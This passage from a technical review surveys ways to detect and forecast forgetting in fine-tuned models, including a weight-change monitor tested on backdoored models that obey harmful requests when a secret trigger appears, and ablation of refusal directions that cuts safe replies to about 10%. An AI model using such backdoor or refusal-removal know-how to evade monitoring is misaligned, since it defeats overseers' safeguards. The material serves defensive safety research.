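This harmonic mean is large only if both changes are large. For changes of 0.2 and 0.6 it is 0.3, while for 0.01 and 0.79, which have the same sum, it is about 0.02.

Across eight checkpoints of Qwen3-4B, this score correlated at 0.89 with the rise in harmful answers. The average correlation over four models was 0.65, and for Phi3.5-Mini it was only 0.30. Correlations averaged 0.06 for the same score on random neurons and 0.23 for KL divergence on the new task, though KL divergence did better on one model. Eight checkpoints from one run are weak evidence, because any two quantities that grow steadily during training will correlate.

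### Splitting a hidden state into features

All these methods require a researcher to choose an ability first. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of features from the hidden states, without labels. Galichin and colleagues use a common version:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder computes a score for every feature from the hidden state x. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Training makes x̂ as close as possible to x. Because only a few features can be active at once, many of them come to represent something recognisable, such as Python code.

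A small example uses a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), no constants, and k = 1. The hidden state (3, 4) gives the three features scores of 3, 4 and 5. TopK keeps only the score of 5, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) reconstructs the hidden state exactly.

Model diffing means comparing the internals of two related models. The simplest way is to train a dictionary on the old model and use it to read both. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) defines the drift of a feature f between the first checkpoint and the last checkpoint T as

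$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0),$$

where ā_f is the feature's average activation over a fixed set of examples. A negative value means that training has suppressed the feature. The paper also checks which tokens activate each feature, since some features respond only to formatting, such as line breaks, and not to the content of a problem.

### Comparing two models on general text

Kassem and colleagues' method, MNEME, trains one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both models. It runs the same general text, about 200 million tokens, through the old and the new model and records the hidden states at layer 14. The crosscoder's shared encoder turns each pair of hidden states into one set of features, and two separate decoders reconstruct the old and the new hidden state from it.

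For each feature, MNEME then estimates how strongly it contributes to the model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning. If a feature for organic chemistry contributes 1.0 before and 0.2 after, fine-tuning has weakened it. A language model reads the passages that activate the feature most, describes what they have in common and assigns a short label such as "chemistry". The method doesn't need labelled questions or the fine-tuning data.

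Kassem and colleagues compared MNEME's predictions with the changes they found in the models. As a baseline, they asked GPT-4o to guess the side effects from the training topic alone.

| Change to the model | What MNEME had to identify | MNEME's accuracy | GPT-4o's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning of hazardous knowledge, three models | MMLU subjects that got worse | 92% to 98% | Much lower |
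| Training on insecure code | MMLU-Pro subjects that got worse | 92.2% | 46.2% |
| Training on insecure code | Features linked to harmful conduct | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| Ten examples of an obedient agent | Features linked to harmful conduct | 82.2% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary instruction data | Features linked to harmful conduct | 92.9% | 94.1% |

These accuracies make MNEME look more reliable than it is. In the second row, it found only 63% of the subjects that had got worse. In the third, its precision was 100% and its accuracy equalled its recall, which is possible only if the test included no unaffected cases and so couldn't produce false alarms. In the last row, guessing without looking at either model was slightly more accurate than MNEME. The paper's introduction also gives lower figures than its results section, including 50% for insecure code and 85% for ordinary instruction data.

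The best-supported use of MNEME is therefore to help choose what to test next. If its output indicates that chemistry features have weakened, a developer can write chemistry questions to test the model.

### Old features in new situations

Galichin and colleagues tested whether a dictionary trained on a pretrained model still works after that model becomes a chat model. They used six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and each dictionary had 65,536 features with 100 active at a time. Switching from ordinary text to conversations raised the unexplained share of the variation by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%.

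The dictionary reconstructed the chat model's hidden states fairly well even on the tokens where the two models' hidden states differed. On 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, their cosine similarity was below 0.9. For these tokens, the dictionary used a different set of features for each model. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model has 100 active features and they share 33, this ratio is 33/167, or about 0.2.

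Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate, which they call feature drift. They tested this on refusals in Gemma 2 2B. From one dictionary, they chose the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the chat model, and the 64 that did so in the pretrained model. Only five appeared in both sets. They then combined the features within each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction.

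The direction from the chat model's set only roughly matched the true refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.51. But removing it cut the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true direction did. With the pretrained model's set, the share fell only to about 70%. So features that existed before safety training came to control refusals after it.

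This study examines how a model learns to refuse and doesn't cover the loss of refusals. If the process also runs in reverse, a fine-tuned model could stop refusing while its dictionary of features stays intact, which would be a loss of access.

### Concepts that return after alignment

A dictionary fitted to the old model can give misleading feature scores for the new one. In the example above, rotating the hidden state (3, 4) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3). The third feature's score falls from 5 to 0, even though the rotation destroys no information.

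Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, corrected for this in image classifiers. They trained a network on one group of image classes, fitted a sparse autoencoder to its hidden states, and then trained the network on further groups. Before reading the new hidden states with the old dictionary, they translated them with the linear map that best reproduces the old ones:

$$\min_{W,b}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert W h_{\text{new}}(x) + b - h_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2.$$

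They fitted the map on training images from the first group and applied it to test images. They call a feature a concept if it activates strongly on at least 5% of the images, and sort the concepts by what happens to them:

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Retained | Still active in the new network |
| Recovered | Inactive at first, active again after translation |
| Decodable | Inactive even after translation, but a linear probe can predict when it would have been active |
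| Lost | Neither translation nor a probe recovers it |

Ordinary training on two groups of CIFAR-10 images lowered accuracy on the first group from 93.3% to 66.9%, and many concepts seemed to disappear. Translation restored a large part of them. On 40 classes from another image collection, tiny-ImageNet, almost no concepts were missing after translation when the network was trained with Learning without Forgetting, which keeps its outputs close to its old ones. In a sequence of ten groups, concepts became harder to predict over time under ordinary training, so some of the damage was probably real.

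Filus and colleagues found that no concept was lost, but their definition required only that the probe correctly detect a concept in one test image. The translation may also overstate what survived, because the map is trained on the old hidden states and could rebuild some concepts from general visual features. Hess and colleagues showed how much a network can represent about classes it was never trained on, so such a network would be a useful comparison. These results also come from small image networks, and a language model may change in less linear ways.

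### Flipped features and missing ones

Even without a rotation, a change in active features can make the damage look worse than it is. In the small dictionary, the hidden state (1.4, 4) activates the third feature, while (1.2, 4) activates the second. The two states have a cosine similarity of 0.999 but share no active features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports a similar contrast in real models, whose hidden states stayed highly aligned after substantial fine-tuning while individual features switched on or off. It helps to check how much a feature's score changed and whether restoring the feature brings the ability back.

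A feature's direction can also change while its meaning stays the same. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) tracked features during language model training and found that their directions kept shifting after their meaning had formed, settling only late in training. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that the set of ten heads most important to a function vector changed slowly during fine-tuning, so a vector taken from the original ten will gradually capture less of the task.

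Comparing many features can still miss some abilities. A crosscoder trained on general text with little Navajo in it may not learn a feature for Navajo grammar, and would then show no change if the model forgot it. Kassem and colleagues note that rare abilities may require extra text on the topic, so researchers would again have to decide in advance which abilities to check. MNEME also examines only one layer, so it can miss damage that begins in a later one.

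## Signals from weights, gradients and new-task data

Probes, patching and feature tracking all require text that exercises the ability in question. A developer without such text can still examine how the weights changed, the direction of the gradients during training, and how the model's predictions changed on the new task. However, some of these measures also need old data.

### Distance and direction

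Joshi and colleagues found weight distance a poor guide to forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same when they compared several measures of it in their small image classifier. The sum of the absolute weight changes explained 34% of the variation in forgetting. The spectral norm, the largest factor by which a weight change can stretch an input, explained 58%. A measure that counts a change more heavily if the old predictions are sensitive to it also explained 58%, but it requires old inputs. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* also found weight distance misleading.

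Counting how many weights changed can mislead too. Earlier work reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a network. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this pattern to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, which rounds away very small changes. Models they trained with 32-bit numbers performed the same, but the changes were no longer limited to a few weights.

Distance is a poor guide because the effect of a change depends on its direction. Wu gives an exact formula for a single linear layer. Let each row of a matrix K be one old input to the layer, so that the layer computes KW, and let fine-tuning add D to the weights W. The singular value decomposition of D gives pieces with input directions v_j, output directions u_j and strengths σ_j. The squared disturbance, summed over all old inputs, is

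$$\lVert KD\rVert^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\lVert Kv_j\rVert^2.$$

Suppose the old inputs are (3, 0) and (4, 0), and two possible updates each have a single piece with a strength of 0.2.

| Input direction of the update | Squared projections of the old inputs | Squared disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), orthogonal to the old inputs | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.04 × 0 = 0 |
| (1, 0), aligned with the old inputs | 9 + 16 = 25 | 0.04 × 25 = 1 |

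The weights move the same distance in both cases, but only the aligned update changes the layer's output on the old inputs. The number of pieces doesn't determine the harm either. In a larger layer, an update with hundreds of pieces is harmless if every piece's input direction is orthogonal to the old inputs.

The formula needs old inputs but not their answers, and it assumes that those inputs reach the layer unchanged. That assumption usually fails in a deep network because earlier layers have also changed. In Wu's N-gram experiment, the formula gives zero for every layer after the second because those weights stayed fixed, yet the hidden states for Navajo questions had drifted 62% by the end of the network. Even a large disturbance causes forgetting only if it lowers the margins of correct answers.

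With enough tasks, some of their updates have to overlap. If m updates together span only q dimensions, the average squared cosine similarity between pairs of them is at least

$$\frac{m-q}{q\,(m-1)}$$

whenever m is larger than q. For seven tasks in four dimensions, this is 0.125, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.35. Merged LoRA has more dimensions available than shared LoRA, which may help to explain why it forgot less in Wu's experiment, but overlapping updates do no damage unless they also affect the old inputs.

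### Monitoring the largest changes

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, monitor a fine-tuned model without its training data by using the largest components of its weight change. In each layer, they take the last matrix in the attention block and the last in the feed-forward block, subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, and decompose the difference. They keep the output directions of the 20 largest components for each matrix, or 40 directions per layer.

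They then run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its hidden states and each direction. If a later conversation produces a similarity outside one of these ranges, the monitor flags the conversation and widens the range. With t directions and n ordinary samples, the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 samples.

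Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on backdoored models, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine setups, it flagged at least 93% of conversations with a trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged only 67% of conversations with a trigger, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations.

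The monitor also worked on two of three models that developers had trained to forget or suppress something. It flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of those about harmful content in another, but only 36% of those about hazardous biology and cybersecurity in a third. The researchers restored 77% of the third model's original score on hazardous biology by adjusting its hidden states along the directions they had found, so the model still stored much of that knowledge.

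These tests don't show that the monitor can find an ability lost by accident. Deliberate unlearning targets the lost topic, so that topic is likely to shape the largest changes. In ordinary fine-tuning, the largest changes may mostly serve the new task. They can still include damage, as in OLMo 2, where removing the top direction restored many old facts. But their size alone doesn't distinguish damage from new learning.

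The method also compares hidden states with the output directions u_j, while the disturbance formula depends on the input directions v_j. A hidden state can point along u_j because of the original model rather than the fine-tuning. The monitor can flag a problem with Navajo only when someone writes in Navajo. Even then, a flag means only that the hidden states are unusual, so someone still has to check whether the answers got worse.

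The method is better suited to finding what training added. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had a language model describe the conversations that best matched each direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one or two in each of the other models. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, and the others used them in 26% and 6%.

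But some large parts of the training data matched few or no directions. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the OLMo training examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, but none of the roughly 1,000 directions had a political label. Mathematics made up 5% to 8% and accounted for 15 directions. They suggest that the mathematics examples may not have changed the model's behaviour much, since it solved only 8.5% of a set of school maths problems. Their analysis could also have missed a real change because it used only the 20 largest pieces per matrix.

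### Intruder directions

A related method looks for unfamiliar directions in the full weight matrix instead of in the update. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, decompose each matrix before and after training and compare the ten strongest directions in the new matrix with all the directions in the old one. They call a new direction y an intruder if

$$\max_i \cos(y, x_i) < \epsilon,$$

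where the x_i are the old directions and ε is a chosen threshold. An intruder doesn't have to lie outside the space that the old directions span. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all the old directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them.

LoRA created many intruders in LLaMA2-7B and in RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the original weights, created almost none, as did LoRA with a very high rank of 2,048 on mathematics. Across RoBERTa models trained with LoRA at several learning rates, the Spearman correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.971. In LLaMA2-7B, it was 0.59. The number of intruders had no significant relation to accuracy on the new task.

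Higher learning rates increased both intruders and forgetting, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one caused the other. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix after training. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, reducing these intruders to 30% of their original strength cut forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.1%. Strengthening intruders increased forgetting.

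Weakening old directions of similar strength also made forgetting worse, but this control removes part of the original model, so it was likely to do harm. A more informative control would weaken an equally large part of the update that contains no intruder, to check whether undoing any part of the training would help as much.

Intruders also accumulated when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each task's LoRA matrices into the weights before starting the next. LoRA had forgotten less than full fine-tuning after a single task, but it lost performance faster over the sequence. The researchers retrained the classifier for each task before every test, so a mismatched output layer can't explain the decline.

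Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that a developer choosing between two models with equal scores on the new task should pick the one with fewer intruders. Counting them requires the original weights but no data. This is reasonable for comparing LoRA runs on the same model, but a count of zero doesn't rule out forgetting, because full fine-tuning caused forgetting with almost no intruders. The count also doesn't show which ability is affected.

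### Why updates hit steep directions

Once training on an old task has brought its gradient close to zero, the damage from new training depends mostly on curvature, as in Watts and colleagues' formula. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, study why new updates so often go where the old loss curves most. They split the rise in the old loss into three factors:

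$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2\,\bar\kappa.$$

Here ‖Δθ‖ is the distance the weights move, κ̄ is the average curvature over all directions, and α is the curvature along the update divided by κ̄. A random update has an α of about 1.

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and the old loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and zero in the rest, for an average of 0.1. If 10% of an update's squared length lies along the high-curvature direction, the curvature along the update is 10 and α is 100. An update of length 0.2 then raises the old loss by 0.2, compared with 0.002 for a typical random update of the same length.

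In Peng and colleagues' networks, nearly 10% of the squared length of the new update lay in the steepest 0.06% of directions. Because of this alignment, the update caused roughly a thousand times more forgetting than a random change would have. The alignment appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text, so task similarity can't fully explain it.

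They trace the alignment to the weights that both tasks share. In a network with two linear layers and a squared-error loss, the gradient for the first layer on one example is

$$\nabla_{W_1}L = W_2^\top e\,x^\top,$$

where x is the input and e is the error in the output. The two tasks have different inputs and errors, but the same W₂ multiplies both. Training on the old task tends to leave W₂ strong in only a few directions, so the new gradients and the steep directions of the old loss end up in the same small part of the weight space. A single-layer network has no W₂ and shows much less alignment.

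Peng and colleagues used this explanation to improve gradient-projection training. Existing methods remove the part of an update that responds to old inputs, in line with the disturbance formula. The new method also removes the part that the old errors share through W₂, which reduced forgetting by a further 8.1% on average. However, the proof covers only linear networks, and the experiments used mainly image tasks, not large language models.

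The curvature estimate tracked the rise in the old loss well early in training, while the first-order estimate captured little of it and sometimes predicted that the loss would fall. But Ruscio and colleagues found that first-order terms dominated most large rises over single steps. The two findings are compatible because they recomputed the gradient at each step, after the model had moved away from the point where the old gradient was close to zero.

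### When a first-order forecast is safe

Su and Zhang tried to identify facts that a planned fine-tuning run would almost certainly preserve. Their first-order model had failed to predict which facts would be forgotten, but it could still limit the risk for some of them. They fine-tuned the model once as a rehearsal, recorded the lowest margin of each old fact, and used their nudges at several points in the run to measure each margin's sensitivity.

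Let a be the distance between the lowest margin and a boundary just above zero, and let R limit how far the margin could move because its sensitivity changes during the run. V estimates the variance that comes from the random order of the training examples, and c is the largest effect of a single step. If R is smaller than a, the probability that the margin crosses the boundary in a new run is at most

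$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-R)^2}{2\,\big(V+c\,(a-R)/3\big)}\right).$$

With a = 1, V = 0.04 and c = 0.02, the limit is 1.7% when R is 0.4 and 34% when R is 0.7. Su and Zhang certify a fact as safe if the limit is below 5%.

The test covered 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed. Setting R to zero certified 81% of the eligible facts, but in 14 combinations the model forgot some of the certified facts significantly more often than the limit allowed. Every fact responsible had R ≥ a. The full formula certified only 24% of the facts, and the models forgot none of these in 34,256 checks, each of one fact in one run.

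The formula strictly applies to a linear approximation of training, so the evidence that it works for real models is empirical. Su and Zhang trained with plain gradient descent for 40 or 80 steps. With Adam, the effects of their nudges were no longer proportional to the size of the nudge after about ten steps, so the method may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning.

The measurements also take a lot of compute, equal to about 38 training runs for a 40-step run. If a fact survives 59 repeats of the training, we can be 95% confident that its risk of being lost is below 5%. For an 80-step run, repeating the training takes less compute than the measurements, which then equal about 68 runs. Someone who plans to fine-tune only once, and already has the old facts and answers, can test the finished model directly.

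The data requirements of all these measures differ considerably:

| Measure | Old data required | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weight distance | None | Both checkpoints |
| Count of intruder directions | None | Both checkpoints |
| Monitoring the largest changes | No labelled data, but relevant inputs have to appear | Both checkpoints and ordinary text |
| Disturbance formula | Inputs without answers | Both checkpoints |
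| Curvature along the update | Inputs with answers | Both checkpoints |
| Su and Zhang's limit | Facts with answers | New-task data and repeated training runs |
| KL divergence on the new task | None | New-task prompts and both models' output probabilities |

### How far predictions move on the new task

KL divergence on the new task reads output probabilities but needs no old prompts or answers. For a new-task prompt x, with probabilities π₀ from the original model and π from the fine-tuned one, it is

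$$\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\Vert\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

The final measure is the average over prompts.

In their main test, Shenfeld and colleagues used a task with several correct answers. A small network saw a picture of a digit and had to name any even digit if the pictured one was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. They pretrained the network on this task and on recognising clothes, fine-tuned it only on the digit task, and then measured how well it still recognised clothes.

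Suppose the original network gives "0" and "4" a probability of 50% each for a picture of an even digit. If fine-tuning changes these to 60% and 40%, the KL divergence is 0.02. If it changes them to 99% and 1%, the KL divergence is 1.61. The network is right every time in both cases, but its predictions have moved much further in the second.

KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and 93% with the roles of the two models reversed. Two ways of choosing the labels for supervised fine-tuning produced different amounts of forgetting, but both fell on the same curve of forgetting against KL divergence.

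The researchers also tested whether keeping KL divergence low reduces forgetting. They computed the correct labels that would change the network's predictions least and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than under reinforcement learning. In another test, training steps that changed the new-task predictions more also tended to point more strongly in the direction that raised the loss on clothes.

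In their language-model experiments, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation, a figure they attribute to noisier estimates of both KL divergence and accuracy. They don't know why the relationship holds, and KL divergence could miss some kinds of damage. One example may be the forgetting that *A Deafening Silence* traced to rare tokens in the output head. These tokens have almost no probability on new-task prompts, so lowering their scores barely changes the KL divergence on those prompts.

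*Retaining by Doing* found a much weaker relationship between KL divergence and the average loss on other tasks, with a correlation of 0.52 across 18 results. These came from training two small models on three new tasks with reinforcement learning and two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on answers from a larger model and one on the model's own correct answers. Squaring the correlation shows that a straight line explains 27% of the variation, while the curves used by Shenfeld and colleagues explained 71% and 96%.

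Part of the gap probably comes from combining different tasks. The paper's figures give much higher correlations within each one:

| New task | Average KL, supervised runs | Average loss on other tasks, supervised runs | Correlation within the task, all methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 47 | 11 points | 0.75 |
| MMLU questions | 25 | 22 points | 0.90 |
| Countdown | 949 | 25 points | 0.90 |

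Training on Countdown produced a KL divergence almost 40 times as large as training on MMLU, but nearly the same amount of forgetting. Answer length may be one reason, since KL divergence adds up over an answer's tokens. Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment avoided this problem because it used one network, one new task and one-word answers. It also included about 500 results per training method, while *Retaining by Doing* estimated each KL divergence from 100 examples.

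But the correlations within tasks also make KL divergence look like a better measure than it is. Each is based on six results, and reinforcement learning always had little KL divergence and little forgetting, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Between the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the one with the larger KL divergence forgot less in four of six comparisons. Some of these differences were small enough to be noise, but the comparisons give little reason to trust KL divergence for choosing between two similar supervised runs.

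A threshold from one task is even less likely to work on another. After supervised fine-tuning on its own MMLU answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a KL divergence of 3 but lost 14 points on other tasks. Llama-3.2-1B had a KL divergence of 71 after reinforcement learning on Countdown and lost no points.

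## How well internal warnings predict forgetting

Most of the measurements described so far compare models after training and show that those that drifted further also forgot more. A developer who wants a warning during training needs a signal that matches separately measured forgetting, changes before the behaviour does, raises few alarms during harmless training, and works on models and data that weren't used to design it.

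### Lead time, rank correlation and false alarms

Lead time is the step at which an ability fails a chosen test minus the step at which the alarm sounds. If the alarm sounds at step 60 and accuracy falls below 90% at step 210, the lead time is 150 steps. If accuracy instead falls below 90% at step 10, the lead time is −50, so the alarm is 50 steps late.

Rank correlation measures whether a signal puts training runs in the right order. Suppose four runs give these results:

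| Run | Drift | Accuracy lost | Rank by drift | Rank by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1 point | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10% | 6 points | 2 | 3 |
| C | 20% | 4 points | 3 | 2 |
| D | 40% | 15 points | 4 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0. With d for these differences and n for the number of runs, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15} = 0.8.$$

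The rank correlation would still be 0.8 if every loss were ten times smaller, so a high value doesn't show how much drift is too much. Easy comparisons, such as A with D, also raise the correlation, but developers usually need help with close ones, such as B with C.

False alarms matter most when serious forgetting is rare. If 10 of 100 runs cause serious forgetting, and a detector flags nine of them and 10% of the 90 harmless runs, half of its 18 alarms are false. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. With a 1% false alarm rate per check, 100 independent checks have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

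### Forecasts from the first pass through the data

The best evidence for an early internal warning comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* covers 48 fine-tuning runs, combining two new tasks (classifying satellite images and pet breeds), full fine-tuning or LoRA, four learning rates and three random seeds. Each run went through its training images six times. The old ability was recognising 100 kinds of objects without being trained for that task, which the original model did with 61.3% accuracy. Retention is the share of that accuracy a fine-tuned model keeps.

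The study computed CKA between the original and fine-tuned models on about 200 unlabelled images from the new task. After the first pass, CKA already had a rank correlation of 0.959 with retention at the end of training. CKA measured at the end of training had nearly the same correlation, 0.960. Testing the model on 1,000 labelled images from the old benchmark after the first pass gave a correlation of 0.967, so CKA predicted retention almost as well as a direct test, without needing labels.

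This early forecast was possible because the ranking of the runs barely changed after the first pass. That pass took place near the peak learning rate, and the median run had completed 40% of its final weight change by then. With a schedule that raises the learning rate more slowly, the first pass might be less informative.

The result also held in 48 further runs on new data (textures and traffic signs), added after the analysis was final. First-pass CKA correlated with final retention at 0.938. But drift in the model's output vectors and plain weight change predicted retention equally well at that point, with correlations of −0.95 and −0.94. These runs are therefore stronger evidence for measuring early than for using CKA specifically.

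A measure that correlates strongly with retention can still lead to a bad choice of run. Across all the texture and traffic-sign runs, final weight change had a correlation of −0.88 with retention. But among the texture runs within two points of the best accuracy on the new task, the one with the smallest weight change had 23.0% retention, when 86.2% was attainable. Choosing by CKA in a similar way among the satellite runs was only modestly better than choosing at random, giving a run with 50.1% retention compared with an average of 41.2% for a random pick.

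Much of the high correlation may come from the learning rate, which a developer knows without measuring anything. In full fine-tuning on satellite images, retention fell from 55.0% at the lowest rate to 3.7% at the highest. A harder test would compare runs with the same learning rate and training method.

In the study, attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over an image, was strongly related to retention within a single task and training method, but the relation was positive in some settings and negative in others. On satellite images, the selected full fine-tuning run raised attention entropy by 0.99% and retained 41.2%, while the selected LoRA run raised it by 0.98% and retained 86.4%. A threshold based on one method would therefore not have worked for the other.

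### An early signal in a language model

The most comparable test in a language model uses output probabilities instead of hidden states. In *Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B with 32 combinations of learning rate and data mixture. At step 20, they measured how evenly each fine-tuned model spread its probability over possible next tokens (its entropy) on general instruction data. The further a model's entropy was from the original model's, in either direction, the lower its MMLU score tended to be at step 150.

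The correlation between early entropy and scores was −0.617, so early entropy explained about 38% of the variation in scores. With 32 runs, a correlation of this size would have a p-value of about 0.0002. The reported p-value is 0.014, which matches about 15 runs, so the analysis may have left some runs out.

Entropy can also miss a change of answer. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and "Lyon" 10%, and fine-tuning swaps the two probabilities, the entropy stays the same.

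To avoid reacting to noise from individual batches, Wu, Yan and colleagues smooth the signal:

$$\bar H_t = 0.9\,\bar H_{t-1}+0.1\,H_t.$$

Suppose the alarm threshold is a rise of 0.25 in the entropy H. If H suddenly rises by 0.5 and stays there, the smoothed value crosses the threshold only at the seventh measurement. Smoothing therefore reduces false alarms but shortens the lead time.

Their system responds to a change in entropy by giving old data more weight in training. With Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU fell from 55.2% to 51.5% under this system and to 48.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. But a fixed mixture of old and new data gave 51.0%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the old data, not the entropy signal. On Qwen3-8B, the system did much better than a fixed mixture (74.6% against 61.6%), though in a single run.

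### One alarm, both late and early

A measure that ranks runs correctly may still raise an alarm too late. An independent researcher tested the timing of alarms in a toy transformer that had learned an ordinary task and a refusal behaviour. After fixing the rule for raising an alarm, the researcher trained the model on an unrelated task with three random seeds and monitored its hidden states and gradients.

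| Ability | Alarm | Failure | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | Step 60 | Step 10 | −50 |
| Refusal, first seed | Step 60 | Step 210 | 150 |
| Refusal, second seed | Step 60 | Step 2,000 | 1,940 |
| Refusal, third seed | Step 60 | Step 300 | 240 |

The alarm sounded at the same step in every run, so the lead times differ only because the abilities failed at different speeds. If an ability's margin m shrinks by v per step, it reaches zero after m/v steps, and

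$$\text{lead time} = \frac{m}{v}-t_{\text{alarm}}.$$

If the margin is 10 and the alarm comes at step 60, an ability that declines by 1 per step uses up its margin at step 10, for a lead time of −50. An ability that declines by 0.05 per step lasts until step 200, for a lead time of 140. The gradients fit this explanation. They were about 0.06 in size for the ordinary task and 0.0002 for refusal, so small changes in the weights could affect the ordinary task much more. But only two abilities were compared, and other differences between them could also have affected the lead times.

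A timer set to step 60 would have produced the same lead times, so the control runs are more informative. The monitor raised no alarm in a null run, which tested whether training alone would trigger it. When the new task used a separate vocabulary, the monitor raised an alarm in all three runs, but refusal failed in only one. The other two count as false alarms, although the refusal margin (the score for refusing minus the score for complying) had shrunk by about 36%.

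This margin may be a better signal than the alarm rule. It fell smoothly in all three original runs, while refusal failed anywhere between steps 210 and 2,000. The researcher noticed this pattern only after the fact, so it needs a new test.

Some internal signals will change too late to warn of forgetting, even when an ability fails slowly. In Luo, Lee and colleagues' grammar model, the old rules disappeared from the outputs long before they disappeared from the hidden states. A probe for stored knowledge would give no warning of this kind of loss. The logit margin is more promising because it determines which answer the model ranks higher.

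### J-Access and the return of unlearned knowledge

A developer may also want to know whether a lost ability will return easily. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score called J-Access to forecast the return of deliberately unlearned knowledge. J-Access measures how often an answer can still be read from a model's intermediate layers when the model no longer writes it.

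They give the model a prompt about an invented author without naming the author. They then take a hidden state h from layer ℓ and translate it into a score for every token:

$$z = W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell h).$$

W_U is the output head and Norm is the final normalisation. The matrix J_ℓ contains average derivatives, which estimate how a change in this hidden state would affect a hidden state in a later layer. The logit lens does not use this matrix.

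If a token from the author's name ranks among the top ten at any of the chosen layers and positions, the name counts as accessible. With A for the share of prompts where this happens,

$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{retain}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{retain}}}.$$

The retain model never trained on these authors. All three shares cover only prompts where the unlearned model doesn't give the name. If the shares are 65% for the unlearned model, 20% for the retain model and 80% for the original, J-Access is (65 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.75.

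Song and colleagues measured J-Access in 398 public models made with eight unlearning methods. The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored higher than the retain model. They then retrained a selection of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with higher J-Access tended to recover more knowledge (rank correlation 0.35) and to take fewer steps to recover (correlation −0.70).

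Among models that had passed a standard test of forgetting, J-Access had a correlation of only 0.18 with the amount recovered. Developers most need a forecast for these models, because their outputs give little sign of a problem. J-Access also couldn't identify which facts would return. Given one fact that returned and one that didn't, it ranked the returning fact higher only 50% to 56% of the time, depending on the version of the score.

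### Training against the score

Song and colleagues next penalized high J-Access during unlearning. The strongest penalty lowered J-Access from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after retraining rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. Lee and colleagues' patching score, which measures how deeply unlearning has removed a fact, hardly changed (0.75 and 0.76).

The likely reason is that the penalty rewards any change that makes the answer harder to read with this method. If a name ranks eighth in the readout, pushing it down to twelfth makes it count as inaccessible. A small change in the hidden state could do this and leave most of the stored information in place. Deleting the information would also lower the score, but the penalty doesn't favor deletion over the small change.

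The penalty also lowered the models' general usefulness score from 0.53 to 0.47, so wider damage may have contributed to the result. Still, in models that hadn't trained against J-Access, a lower score went with fewer forgotten facts returning. Models with deep removal by the RMU method scored 0.05, and none of their forgotten facts returned. Those with shallow removal scored 0.59, and 69.5% returned.

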